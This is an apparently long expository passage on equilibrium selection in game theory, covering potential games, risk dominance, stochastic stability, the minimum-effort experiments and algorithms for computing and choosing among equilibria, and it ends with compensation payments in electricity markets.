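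In a two-player game with an exact potential, the equilibrium with the lower potential always has the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Suppose both players choose differently in the strict equilibria A and B, and B has the higher potential. If player 1 leaves A first, the potential rises by player 1's loss at A. When player 2 follows, it falls by player 2's loss at B. Since the potential ends higher, player 1's loss at A must be greater than player 2's loss at B. Reversing the order of the moves shows that player 2's loss at A is greater than player 1's loss at B, so the product of the losses is larger at A.

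The equilibria (4, 5) and (5, 4) have the same potential. In either one, a player who alone switches to the number it plays in the other loses 3.5, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. No rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the players alike can choose between them, because swapping the players turns one equilibrium into the other.

Crawford illustrates the problem with two drivers who meet at an intersection. One should go and the other should stop, but identical drivers have no way to tell who should do which. A traffic light solves this by giving them different roles. In the quantity game, a public coin toss could decide who chooses 5. Neither player would want to deviate from the result, and each would have an expected cost of −91.75. Without such a signal, the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is mixed, with each choosing 4 or 5 with equal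 probability, at a slightly worse expected cost of −90.

### Where best-response play leads

Another way to predict the outcome is to follow how players adjust over time, most simply by assuming that they keep choosing best responses to each other's latest choices. In the quantity game, players who move in turn always reach an equilibrium because the game has a potential, but their starting point determines which one. If player 1 moves first, only player 2's starting number affects which equilibrium they reach.

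| Player 2's starting number | Equilibrium reached |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | (6, 3) |
| 4 | (5, 4) |
| 5 | (4, 5) |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | (3, 6) |

Play reaches each of the two risk-dominant equilibria from only one of the ten starting numbers. If both players move at the same time, play reaches an equilibrium from 34 of the 100 starting profiles. From the other 66, it ends in a cycle, such as the one between (3, 3) and (6, 6).

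In a game without a potential, players may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists and they move one at a time. They may enter a trap, a group of profiles that contains no equilibrium and that players cannot leave through improving moves. The smallest possible trap has four profiles, like the cycle in the matching game.

In large random games with two options per player, traps rarely keep best-response play from reaching a pure equilibrium if one exists. Amiet and colleagues prove that when ties have probability zero and the game has a pure equilibrium, play reaches an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 as the number of players grows. They prove that play also converges when the probability of a tie is positive but below about 0.68. A higher tie probability makes both equilibria and traps more common, so it was unclear whether play would reach an equilibrium or a trap first.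 Collevecchio and colleagues prove that it reaches an equilibrium first, with probability approaching 1, for every tie probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Some equilibria may still be unreachable, because no improving move leads to an equilibrium where every player is indifferent between its two options. With *N* players and a tie probability of α, the expected number of such isolated equilibria is (2α)ᴺ, because there are 2ᴺ profiles and all *N* players must be indifferent. As *N* increases, this number approaches zero if α is below ½ and grows if α is above ½. Amiet and colleagues prove that when α is positive and below ½, best-response play can reach every equilibrium of a large game from any given starting point.

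These results do not establish how long convergence takes. In simulations with 15 players, Collevecchio and colleagues found that the median time fell as the tie probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The results also depend on having many players with two options each. In a random game with two players, many options and no ties, best-response play usually gets caught in a cycle. Players who accept any improvement, not just the best one, reach an equilibrium if the game has one.

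### Rare mistakes

Best-response play stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and Young in separate work, added a small chance of mistakes to this process, so that play eventually leaves every equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time play spends there does not shrink to zero as the chance of a mistake does.

Suppose 99 people play the stag hunt with each other. At each step, one randomly chosen person picks the better option given the group's current behaviour, but with probability ε picks the other by mistake. The risky option is better only if more than 80% of the group choose it. If everybody chooses the risky option, 20 mistakes are enough to make the safe option better, but if everybody chooses the safe option, it takes 80 mistakes to make the risky one better. When ε is small, 80 mistakes are far less likely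 than 20, so the group spends almost all of its time at the safe equilibrium. In symmetric games with two options, this process generally selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

A common objection to stochastic stability is that the long run may be too long to matter. Suppose ε is 1%, everybody starts with the risky option, and each player reconsiders once a second on average. A group of nine leaves the risky equilibrium after as few as two mistakes, which takes less than three minutes on average. The group of 99 takes more than 80 billion years. Its history, not stochastic stability, would then determine what we observe.

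The wait is much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993. If the 99 people form a circle and each cares only about the two people next to them, someone with one safe and one risky neighbour expects 500 from the risky option and 800 from the safe one. One person choosing the safe option by mistake can therefore lead the whole circle to switch to it, in about a minute if people revise their choices at the same rate as before.

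### Why the kind of mistake matters

Counting mistakes does not select a single equilibrium of the quantity game, because one mistake can lead from any equilibrium to any other. For example, if player 1 mistakenly chooses 5 at (3, 6) and player 2 responds before player 1 corrects the error, player 2 chooses 4 and play reaches (5, 4). If every wrong number is equally likely, all four equilibria are stochastically stable. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at each equilibrium approaches 40% for (3, 6) and (6, 3) and 10% for the other two. These shares match the number of starting points that lead to each equilibrium in the table above.

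The result reverses if mistakes that lose a player more payoff are less likely. Under the logit rule, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, a player chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η measures the noise. If the game has a potential P and players revise one at a time, the share of time they spend at each profile in the long run is proportional to exp(−P/η).

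This is because, when two profiles A and B differ in only one player's choice, that player faces the same options in both. The player's chance of moving from A to B, divided by the chance of moving from B to A, is therefore exp((P(A) − P(B))/η). The formula gives the same ratio for the share of time at B divided by the share at A. Play then moves from A to B as often as from B to A, so the shares do not change.

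With η = 1, players in the quantity game are at (4, 5) or (5, 4) about 95% of the time, split equally between the two, and at (3, 6) or (6, 3) less than 2% of the time. The difference arises because the deviation loss is 1.5 for the first step from (3, 6) towards (4, 5) and 5.5 for the first step back.

Less noise makes the selection sharper but slower. With η = 0.1, player 1 moves from 3 to 4 at (3, 6) only about once in three million revisions. Blume's result also requires an exact potential and that players revise one at a time. Predicting the outcome of the quantity game therefore requires knowing both the players' payoffs and how they make mistakes.

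### The minimum-effort game

In the games so far, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, or there are only two to choose from. The minimum-effort game has many equilibria, and everybody ranks them in the same order. Each of *n* players chooses an integer effort from 1 to 7, and player *i* receives

a · min(e) − b · eᵢ,

plus a constant, where a > b > 0 and min(e) is the lowest effort in the group. It describes a team whose slowest member holds up everybody else.

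Every player's global optimum is for everybody to choose 7, and this is a strict equilibrium. Every lower common effort is also a strict equilibrium, because a player who raises its effort alone loses *b* per unit and gains nothing, while a player who lowers it alone saves *b* per unit but loses *a*. The game has no other pure equilibria, because any player whose effort is above the minimum could reduce it without reducing output. The game therefore has seven strict equilibria, each better for everybody than the one below it.

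The game has a potential, which players now want to maximise:

V = a · min(e) − b · Σe, where Σe is the sum of all the efforts.

When one player changes effort, the other players' efforts stay fixed, so the potential *V* changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. At a common effort *e*, *V* is (*a* − *nb*)*e*, which is highest at effort 7 if *n* < *a*/*b* and at effort 1 if *n* > *a*/*b*. If *n* equals *a*/*b*, all seven equilibria have the same potential.

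Group size matters because the players have to move one at a time. To raise a group's effort from 3 to 4, the first n − 1 players each lose b by moving, and the last gains a − b, so these changes sum to a − nb. When all players choose effort e, their total payoff, apart from the constant, is n(a − b)e, which is highest at e = 7 for any group size.

The best-known experiments on the game used a = $0.20 and b = $0.10, so the critical group size was two. The same threshold follows from how confident a player must be that the others will choose 7. If each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if pⁿ⁻¹ is greater than b/a, which is one half here.

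| Number of players | Potential at common effort e, in dollars | Required probability that each other player chooses 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.10e | 71% |
| 15 | −1.30e | 95% |

### The experiments of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports those experiments. Students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16, without communicating, and learned the group's minimum after each round. The constant in the payoff was $0.60. Choosing 1 guaranteed a player $0.70 per round, while choosing 7 earned $1.30 if everybody else did too, but $0.10 if anyone chose 1.

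Most groups played several versions in sequence, and Crawford reports the results.

| Version | Effort cost b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, 10 rounds | $0.10 | Efforts varied widely at first; 72% of players reached 1 within 10 rounds |
| Whole group, effort free | $0 | 84% chose 7 at once; 96% had reached it by round 5 |
| Whole group, effort costly again | $0.10 | 84% reached 1 within 5 rounds |
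| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% reached 7 within 7 rounds |

The large groups moved towards the worst equilibrium, contrary to the prediction of payoff dominance. They probably understood the game, since almost everybody chose 7 when effort was free. This coordination did not last once effort became costly again.

The potential explains much of the pattern. In large groups it is highest when everyone chooses 1, and when effort is free it is highest when everyone chooses 7. For pairs it is the same at every common effort, which fits the lack of a trend among players who changed partners but does not explain why fixed pairs reached 7. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs, unlike those in the other treatments, may have chosen their efforts partly to influence their partner's later choices.

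In another experiment by the same team, groups of nine again chose numbers from 1 to 7, but each player's payoff depended on the group's median instead of its minimum, and on how far the player's choice was from that median. With a few minor exceptions, each group settled at the median of its own first round rather than falling to the lowest number. One cautious player can lower a group's minimum but has little effect on its median. Devetag and Ortmann add that large deviations also reduced payoffs much more in the median game, so the two experiments differ in more than one respect.

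### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt tested the role of the potential by varying the effort cost, which leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. They set *a* to 1, so the potential is highest at the highest effort when n · b is below 1 and at the lowest effort when n · b is above 1. Their players could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and changed partners every round.

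With two players, average effort began near the middle of the range at both costs. In the last three of ten rounds, it was 159 when effort cost 0.25 per unit and 126 when effort cost 0.75. With three players, average effort rose to the upper limit when the cost was 0.1 and fell when the cost was 0.5. Average effort moved in the predicted direction each time, but the two-player groups did not reach the extremes of 170 and 110. A logit model with one noise parameter, fitted to the two-player data, gives averages of 154 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher cost.

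Efforts were more extreme in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt with integer choices and costs of 0.1 and 0.9. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that players coordinated well on 170 at the low cost, but chose 110 about half the time at the high cost. The paper offers an explanation based on regret. If effort costs *c* per unit, the maximum regret of a player who chooses *e* is the larger of c(e − 110), if the other player chose 110, and (1 − c)(170 − e), if the other chose 170. This maximum regret is below average for efforts from 110 to 140 at the high cost and from 140 to 170 at the low cost.

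### Avoiding the worst equilibrium

Several teams have repeated the original large-group experiment with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and found the same slide to the lowest effort. But Devetag and Ortmann's survey also lists changes that improve coordination:

- **A larger reward.** Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff at the best equilibrium while keeping the payoff at the lowest effort the same, and more groups succeeded.
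- **More rounds.** Berninghaus and Ehrhart played more rounds for less money each, which makes it cheaper to try a higher effort. Coordination improved, but not all groups reached the best equilibrium.
- **Smaller steps.** Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 effort levels, and efforts crept upwards. They also doubled the number of rounds, so the finer steps may not be the only cause.
- **Communication.** In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, players often failed to coordinate on the risky option without communication. Messages in one direction helped somewhat, and messages in both directions eliminated the failures.

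Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their evidence shows that groups can avoid failure, but how common it is outside the laboratory depends on how often real groups have conditions that help them coordinate, such as small size, low effort costs, communication and chances to experiment. Large teams that mostly lack these conditions still resemble the original experiment.

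*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that players commit to rules instead of fixed efforts. In a minimum-effort game, the best-response rule is to match the lowest effort among the others. A player bound by this rule can agree to work hard without the risk of being the only one who does. The paper proves that, in games where the benefit of effort only slightly exceeds its cost, no other rule does better against opponents whose efforts never fall when others' efforts rise. This result does not cover the 1990 experiments, where the benefit was twice the cost.

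### Attitudes to risk

The calculations above assume that players care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, drop this assumption. In their model, a player values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the average. If β is positive, good outcomes weigh more heavily and the player is risk-seeking. If β is negative, bad outcomes weigh more heavily and the player is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

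Mohammadi and colleagues study groups of players who revise their choices one at a time and make rare mistakes, either all equally likely or following the logit rule. In some symmetric games with two options, one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other uses the option with the better worst case. They prove that making the players of such a game more risk-seeking shifts the long-run outcome from the safer equilibrium to the one with the higher payoff. If one equilibrium has both advantages, it is stochastically stable whatever the players' attitude to risk.

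In the stag hunt with equally likely mistakes, a large group selects the risky equilibrium only if its members have a strong enough taste for risk to prefer a fair coin toss between 1,000 and nothing to a certain 800. In the two-player minimum-effort game with the 1990 payoffs and only efforts 1 and 7 allowed, the two equilibria are tied when players care only about average payoffs, so players select 1 if they are even slightly risk-averse and 7 if they are even slightly risk-seeking.

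### How well selection theory predicts people's choices

Most of these experiments use a few games designed to reveal a particular conflict. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested Harsanyi and Selten's procedure on a much broader set. They generated 883,320 symmetric two-player games in which each player picks a whole number from a range. They then drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited people online to play them. They analyzed choices from 4,249 people, about three per game.

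Equilibrium selection was a problem in these games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. A slightly modified version of the procedure produced a prediction for 1,487 games, only 467 of which had a single symmetric equilibrium. The selected equilibrium was payoff-dominant in 328 games and risk-dominant in 1,026, and 59% of the selected equilibria were pure.

A pure prediction gives zero probability to every choice but one, so Manning and Horton assumed that people follow the prediction 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. On a geometric average, their own method, which simulates players with a language model, gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the Harsanyi–Selten prediction did, and 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess over all the numbers. The Harsanyi–Selten prediction therefore gave those choices a little over a tenth less probability than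 the uniform guess did.

This measure penalizes confident predictions heavily. In a game with ten options, a pure prediction beats the uniform guess only if at least 43% of people choose the predicted number. The participants also played their game only once, so they couldn't learn what others would do. In the 1990 experiments, efforts in the large groups also varied widely in the first round, and most players reached the lowest effort only after several more rounds.

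## Computing the equilibria and choosing among them

A regulator who doesn't want to leave the outcome to the players' habits and mistakes can compute the equilibria and recommend one. In the quantity game, a table with ten columns is enough to find them. But if two players can each choose any subset of 50 items, there are 2¹⁰⁰ profiles (about 10³⁰), too many for any computer to go through.

### Checking a profile and deciding existence

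Checking whether a single profile is an equilibrium is much easier. It takes one optimisation per player, to compute the player's best response to the others' choices and see whether it beats the current choice. With two players and 50 items, that means solving two knapsack problems. These are NP-hard in general, but good software often solves them in milliseconds.

Deciding whether any profile would pass this check is harder. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for integer programming games, and Dragotto and Scatamacchia proved the same for knapsack games with only two players. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there an A such that, for every B, some easily checked condition holds?" Here A is a profile, B is a deviation by one player, and the condition is that the deviation does not benefit that player. Questions in the more familiar class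 NP omit the "for every B" part. An example is whether some set of items fits into a knapsack and is worth at least 100.

"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are the same class, which most researchers consider unlikely, no general method can turn the existence question into a single integer program of manageable size. Practical methods therefore alternate between proposing a profile and checking it.

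### Two easier cases

In a potential game, minimising the potential always finds an equilibrium. This removes the second layer of the question, but the minimisation can still be hard.

Players can find an equilibrium by making improving moves until no one can improve further, but this can take many moves. Suppose 50 players have binary choices and symmetric pairwise interactions. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, the potential is an integer between −1,275 and 1,275, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so there are at most 2,550 moves. If the coefficients can be as large as a billion, this upper bound rises to trillions of moves.

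Problems like this belong to the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", in which an improving step is easy to find and the steps must eventually end, but there may be extremely many of them. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. But they also showed that if all players travel between the same two points and delays never fall as traffic rises, a standard network-flow algorithm quickly minimises the potential.

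The other easier case is a game with few variables, however wide their ranges. Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne used a technique by Alexander Barvinok that describes a large set of integers with a short formula. For example, the sum 1 + z + z² + … + z⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ has one term for each integer from 0 to 999,999, but equals (1 − z¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − z). Similar formulas exist for the integer points of a polytope, and algorithms can combine them to describe the set of equilibria.

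This method lists all equilibria efficiently if the total number of variables is fixed and the payoffs consist of a fixed number of linear pieces of a suitable form. A game in which two players each choose one number has two variables, whether the numbers go up to ten or ten billion, but a single player choosing among 50 projects has 50 variables. Dragotto and Scatamacchia note that there is no computational evidence that the method works well in practice.

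### Splitting the game into regions

The standard way to solve an integer program is branch and bound. It splits the set of feasible points into regions and solves the continuous relaxation of each. The relaxed minimum is a lower bound for every integer point in the region, so the algorithm can discard the region if it has already found something better elsewhere. Sagratella points out that games generally offer no such bound, because each player minimises a different function. His branching method keeps the splitting:

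1. Take a region and find an equilibrium of the relaxed game in which all players must stay inside that region.
2. If one of its numbers is fractional, such as 4.5, split the region into a part where that number is at most 4 and a part where it is at least 5.
3. If all its numbers are integers, check whether the profile is an equilibrium of the original game and record it if so. Then remove this profile and split the rest of the region.
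4. Repeat until no regions are left.

Without a way to discard profiles, this would eventually visit all of them. Sagratella shows that discarding a region because its relaxed equilibrium consists of integers but fails the check in step 3 can lose equilibria of the original game. In his example, player 1 chooses x at cost (7/16)x² − xy + ½x, and player 2 chooses y at cost ½y² − ¾xy, where both are integers from −1 to 2. In the region where x and y are at least 0, the only relaxed equilibrium is (0, 0). It fails the check because player 1 can lower its cost from 0 to −1/16 by choosing −1, which is outside the region. But the region contains two equilibria of the original game, (1, 1) and (2, 2).

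Sagratella uses a safer rule. It applies when a variable is at its lower limit in the relaxed equilibrium because raising it would increase its player's cost, even though the other variables have the values that make raising it most attractive. For cost functions like those used here, raising the variable is then unattractive everywhere in the region, so every equilibrium in the region has it at that limit. A corresponding rule covers upper limits. In the example above, the rule does not apply to player 1's number, because *y* is at its lowest value and a higher *y* would make raising *x* more attractive.

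The rule works well in the quantity game. Splitting both numbers at 4.5 gives four regions of 25 profiles each. Where both numbers are at most 4, the relaxed equilibrium is (4, 4). Each player would like a higher number there, and would want it even more if the other's number were lower, so the rule leaves only (4, 4), which fails the check. The rule likewise leaves only (5, 5) where both numbers are at least 5, and that fails too. These two checks eliminate half of the 100 profiles. Each of the other two regions contains two equilibria.

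Sagratella's numerical tests, which include a faster method for games that split into two groups of variables, go up to 1,000 variables.

### Zero Regrets on the knapsack game

The branching method finds equilibria in no useful order, so anyone who wants the best one has to find them all. Dragotto and Scatamacchia's Zero Regrets algorithm instead starts with the most desirable profile and works down. It relies on a simple fact. Fix any choice x̃ᵢ of player *i*. In every equilibrium, the player must do at least as well as it would by switching to that choice:

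uᵢ(x̃ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff. Together, these inequalities exclude every profile that is not an equilibrium and no profile that is. There may be far too many to write down, so the algorithm adds one only when it needs it.

In the knapsack game, xᵢ and yᵢ again show whether players 1 and 2 take item *i*. Let zᵢ be 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints can enforce this, so the total payoff becomes a linear function:

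6x₁ + x₂ + 4y₁ + 2y₂ − 5z₁ + 5z₂.

Its maximum is 8, which the players reach if player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes item 2. Player 2 gets 2 there but would get 3 from item 1. In general, item 1 would give player 2 a payoff of 4 − x₁, so every equilibrium must satisfy

4 − x₁ ≤ 4y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂.

This inequality removes the six profiles in which player 2 does not take item 1, including the proposed one. The highest total among the remaining three is 5, reached when both players take item 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is the best equilibrium. The price of stability is 8/5.

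In discussing the example, Dragotto and Scatamacchia treat player 1 as content with the first proposal, although player 1 could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by switching to item 2. This does not affect the result, because one violated inequality is enough to reject a profile.

To list all equilibria, the algorithm records each one it finds, adds a constraint that excludes only that profile, and continues. The table shows the steps of a complete run.

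| Proposal: player 1, player 2 | Total payoff | Who gains by switching | Profiles removed | Profiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, item 2 | 8 | Player 2, to item 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Item 1, item 1 | 5 | Nobody, so record it | 1 | 2 |
| Item 2, item 1 | 5 | Player 1, to item 1 | 2 | 0 |

When no profile is left, the list is complete. If the list is empty, the game has no pure equilibrium. The matching game ends with an empty list. It has four possible inequalities, one for each choice of each player, and each removes exactly one profile, so the algorithm has to propose all four profiles before it can conclude that there is no pure equilibrium.

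An authority can replace the total payoff with another objective, such as the worse-off player's payoff, as long as linear constraints can express it. Minimising the total payoff gives the worst equilibrium and therefore the exact price of anarchy. If a game has no equilibrium, one can find its most stable profile by subtracting ε from the left side of every inequality and minimising ε. For the parity game, the minimum ε is 0.5.

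In Dragotto and Scatamacchia's tests, the algorithm took less than half a second on average for knapsack games with two players and 25 items, but it reached its 30-minute limit in seven of nine games with three players and 100 items. The best equilibrium was usually close to the social optimum, which was on average at most 8% higher in all but one of the groups of games where the algorithm found an equilibrium.

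### When a deviation may be unavailable

Zero Regrets assumes that every deviation is always possible, which is false when players share a limit. In October 2026, Hao and colleagues extended the method to such games by making each inequality conditional. Take their earlier example, in which a shared limit lets player 1 choose 4 only if player 2's number *y* is 1 or 2. Player 1's cost for choosing *x* is (6 − x)y, so 4 would cost it 2y. The inequality for this deviation is

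(6 − x)y ≤ 2y + 24δ,

where δ is 0 if the deviation is possible and 1 if it is not. At (3, 2), player 1's cost is 6 and it could have 4, so the inequality excludes the profile. At (2, 4), the deviation would break the shared limit. The right side rises to 32, more than any possible cost, and the inequality has no effect.

Hao and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,300 games, with a limit of ten minutes each. It found an equilibrium in all but 43 and proved that 16 of those have none. In 3,206 games, it also proved that no other equilibrium has a lower total cost.

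Fifteen of the games without an equilibrium are packing games. Each player divides its units among bins of limited capacity, and the users of a bin split its cost in proportion to the space they use. Previously, researchers knew of only one game in this family without a pure equilibrium. When Hao and colleagues found no exact equilibrium in a game, they looked for a profile that minimizes the largest ratio of any player's cost to the cost of its best response. In the packing games, they found profiles where this ratio is between 1.009 and 1.081.

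### A bound from total regret

Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems*, supply the bound that Sagratella's method lacks. The sum of all players' regrets is never negative and is zero exactly at the equilibria, so they search for an equilibrium by minimising it. A region where this sum must be positive contains no equilibrium.

The parity game shows how effective this can be. Its two regrets, ½(x + y − 9)² and ½(y − x)², add up to

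(x − 4.5)² + (y − 4.5)².

If fractions are allowed, the minimum total is 0, at (4.5, 4.5). We can split the game into one part where *x* is at most 4 and another where *x* is at least 5. The total is at least 0.25 in both parts, even if *y* can be fractional, so one split is enough to prove that the game has no pure equilibrium.

Most games have no such formula, because computing a regret requires solving the player's optimisation problem. The algorithm starts with an upper bound on each player's best-response cost, so it initially underestimates the regrets. Whenever it reaches an integer profile that is not an equilibrium, it computes the players' best responses and adds inequalities that tighten these bounds. For games with shared limits, it uses a different kind of inequality, which often holds only in the current region.

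Unlike Zero Regrets, the method also handles games in which some variables are continuous. Of 56 games with quadratic costs, it found an equilibrium in 33 and proved that 19 have none. Schwarze and Stein's later version of the branching approach found an equilibrium in 21 and did not prove for any game that none exists.

This generality makes it slower than specialised methods on the games they can solve. It solved one of nine knapsack games with two players and 75 items within the time limit, while Zero Regrets solved all nine. It solved 34% of 1,260 knapsack games with shared limits within an hour. Hao and colleagues' algorithm found an equilibrium in all 1,260, in 0.066 seconds on average. But these games are a weak test of choosing among equilibria. Each player's payoff depends only on its own items, so the total payoff is a potential and a single integer program finds the best equilibrium.

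### Random restarts with 84 counties

All these exact methods become slow when there are many players. *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications* (Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem with 84 players, each a county in Minnesota. Each county has a budget for inspecting boats, which can carry invasive species from one lake to another, and decides which of its lakes get an inspection station. A station at either end of a trip covers it. A selfish county values only the coverage of risky boats arriving at its own lakes, so it would rather have another county inspect them before they leave.

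The search begins with a random profile. In each round, the counties take turns in random order, and each switches to a best response if it can improve. If a whole round passes without a change, the profile is an equilibrium. If this has not happened after, say, 20 rounds, the search starts again from a new random profile. Restarting is a simple way to escape traps, which are generally too hard to detect.

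If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected number of best-response problems is at most *nR*/*q*, where *n* is the number of players and *R* is the maximum number of rounds per attempt. For 84 players, 20 rounds and *q* = ½, this bound is 3,360. The search almost surely succeeds eventually if some starting profiles can lead to an equilibrium within *R* rounds, but it cannot prove that a game has no equilibrium.

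In the Minnesota problem, plain Zero Regrets found no equilibrium in an hour. With the random search built in, the algorithm found five, the first after about 13 minutes. The best of these covers 761,400 trips, counting a trip once for each species it could bring to a lake that does not have it yet. Lee and colleagues' computations show that no equilibrium covers more than 861,700, which does not prove their claim that the one covering 761,400 is socially optimal. The best plan they found without requiring an equilibrium covers 887,700, about 17% more than the best equilibrium found.

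That gap would disappear if each county also valued the coverage of boats leaving its lakes. Its payoff would then include every trip that its stations can affect, so the statewide total would be a potential. The plan that maximises this total would therefore be an equilibrium.

### Paying players to accept an outcome

An authority that can't change what players value may be able to pay them. Huppmann and Siddiqui (2015), in *An exact solution method for binary equilibrium problems with compensation*, call an outcome a "quasi-equilibrium" if it is an equilibrium only with compensation payments. The smallest payment that keeps a player from deviating equals that player's regret. In the parity game, a payment of 0.5 to player 1 for choosing 4 makes (4, 4) stable.

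Payments can also support an outcome that is better than any equilibrium. In the quantity game, player 2 could gain 14 by leaving the social optimum, (8, 0), so a payment of 14 for choosing 0 makes that profile an equilibrium. The payment is much smaller than the 94.5 by which the total at (8, 0) exceeds the best equilibrium total.

However, the four original equilibria remain, and player 2 earns at least 49.5 in each of them. A payment that covers player 2's regret does not make up for its loss compared with another equilibrium. If player 1 instead paid 144 to player 2, both would end up with 144, which is what each gets in its favourite equilibrium.

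An authority that picks a profile with the highest total before working out the payments may pay more than it needs to for that total. In the knapsack game, two profiles have the highest total of 8. If player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes item 2, each has a regret of 1, so the payments add up to 2. If both take item 2, player 1 has no regret but player 2 has a regret of 3, so the payments add up to 3.

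Power plants have start-up costs, but electricity prices usually reflect only the cost of producing one more unit. Market operators often compute the cheapest schedule first, then set prices, and finally pay plants that would otherwise lose money. Fees or levies on market participants usually fund these "uplift" payments and may distort the market. Huppmann and Siddiqui therefore propose choosing the schedule and the payments together. For every plant, their model compares the profit from being on with the profit from being off, and weighs the efficiency of the schedule against the payments needed to support it.

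To see the trade-off, suppose customers need 100 units of electricity and plant A supplies 80 of them at a cost of 20 each. Plant B or plant C, each with a capacity of 20, must supply the rest. Plant B costs 30 per unit in fuel and 100 to start up, while plant C costs 35 per unit in fuel and 20 to start up. The price equals the fuel cost of the most expensive plant that is running, and each plant takes this price as given.

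| | Plant B runs | Plant C runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total production cost | 2,300 | 2,320 |
| Price per unit | 30 | 35 |
| Compensation needed | 100 | 20 |
| Customers' bill, including compensation | 3,100 | 3,520 |

Running plant C raises production costs by 20 but lowers the compensation by 80. It also raises the customers' bill, because plant A receives the higher price on all its units. A small compensation budget is therefore not always good for customers.

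Many markets guarantee that no plant loses money by taking part, which can make compensation more expensive than necessary. Suppose a plant loses 100 by running but would lose 60 by shutting down. A payment of 40 is enough to keep it running, but the guarantee requires 100.

Some markets also forbid payments to plants that are not running. Huppmann and Siddiqui argue that this can reduce welfare. In the example, if plant B's start-up cost rises to 130 and its capacity to 40, the cheapest schedule is to run plant C, which costs 2,320, compared with 2,330 for running plant B. But at a price of 35, plant B would earn 40 × 5 − 130 = 70 by starting up, so the operator would have to pay it 70 to stay off, in addition to the 20 for plant C. If the rules forbid the payment to plant B, the operator has to run plant B instead, which raises the production cost by 10 and the compensation from 90 to 130.
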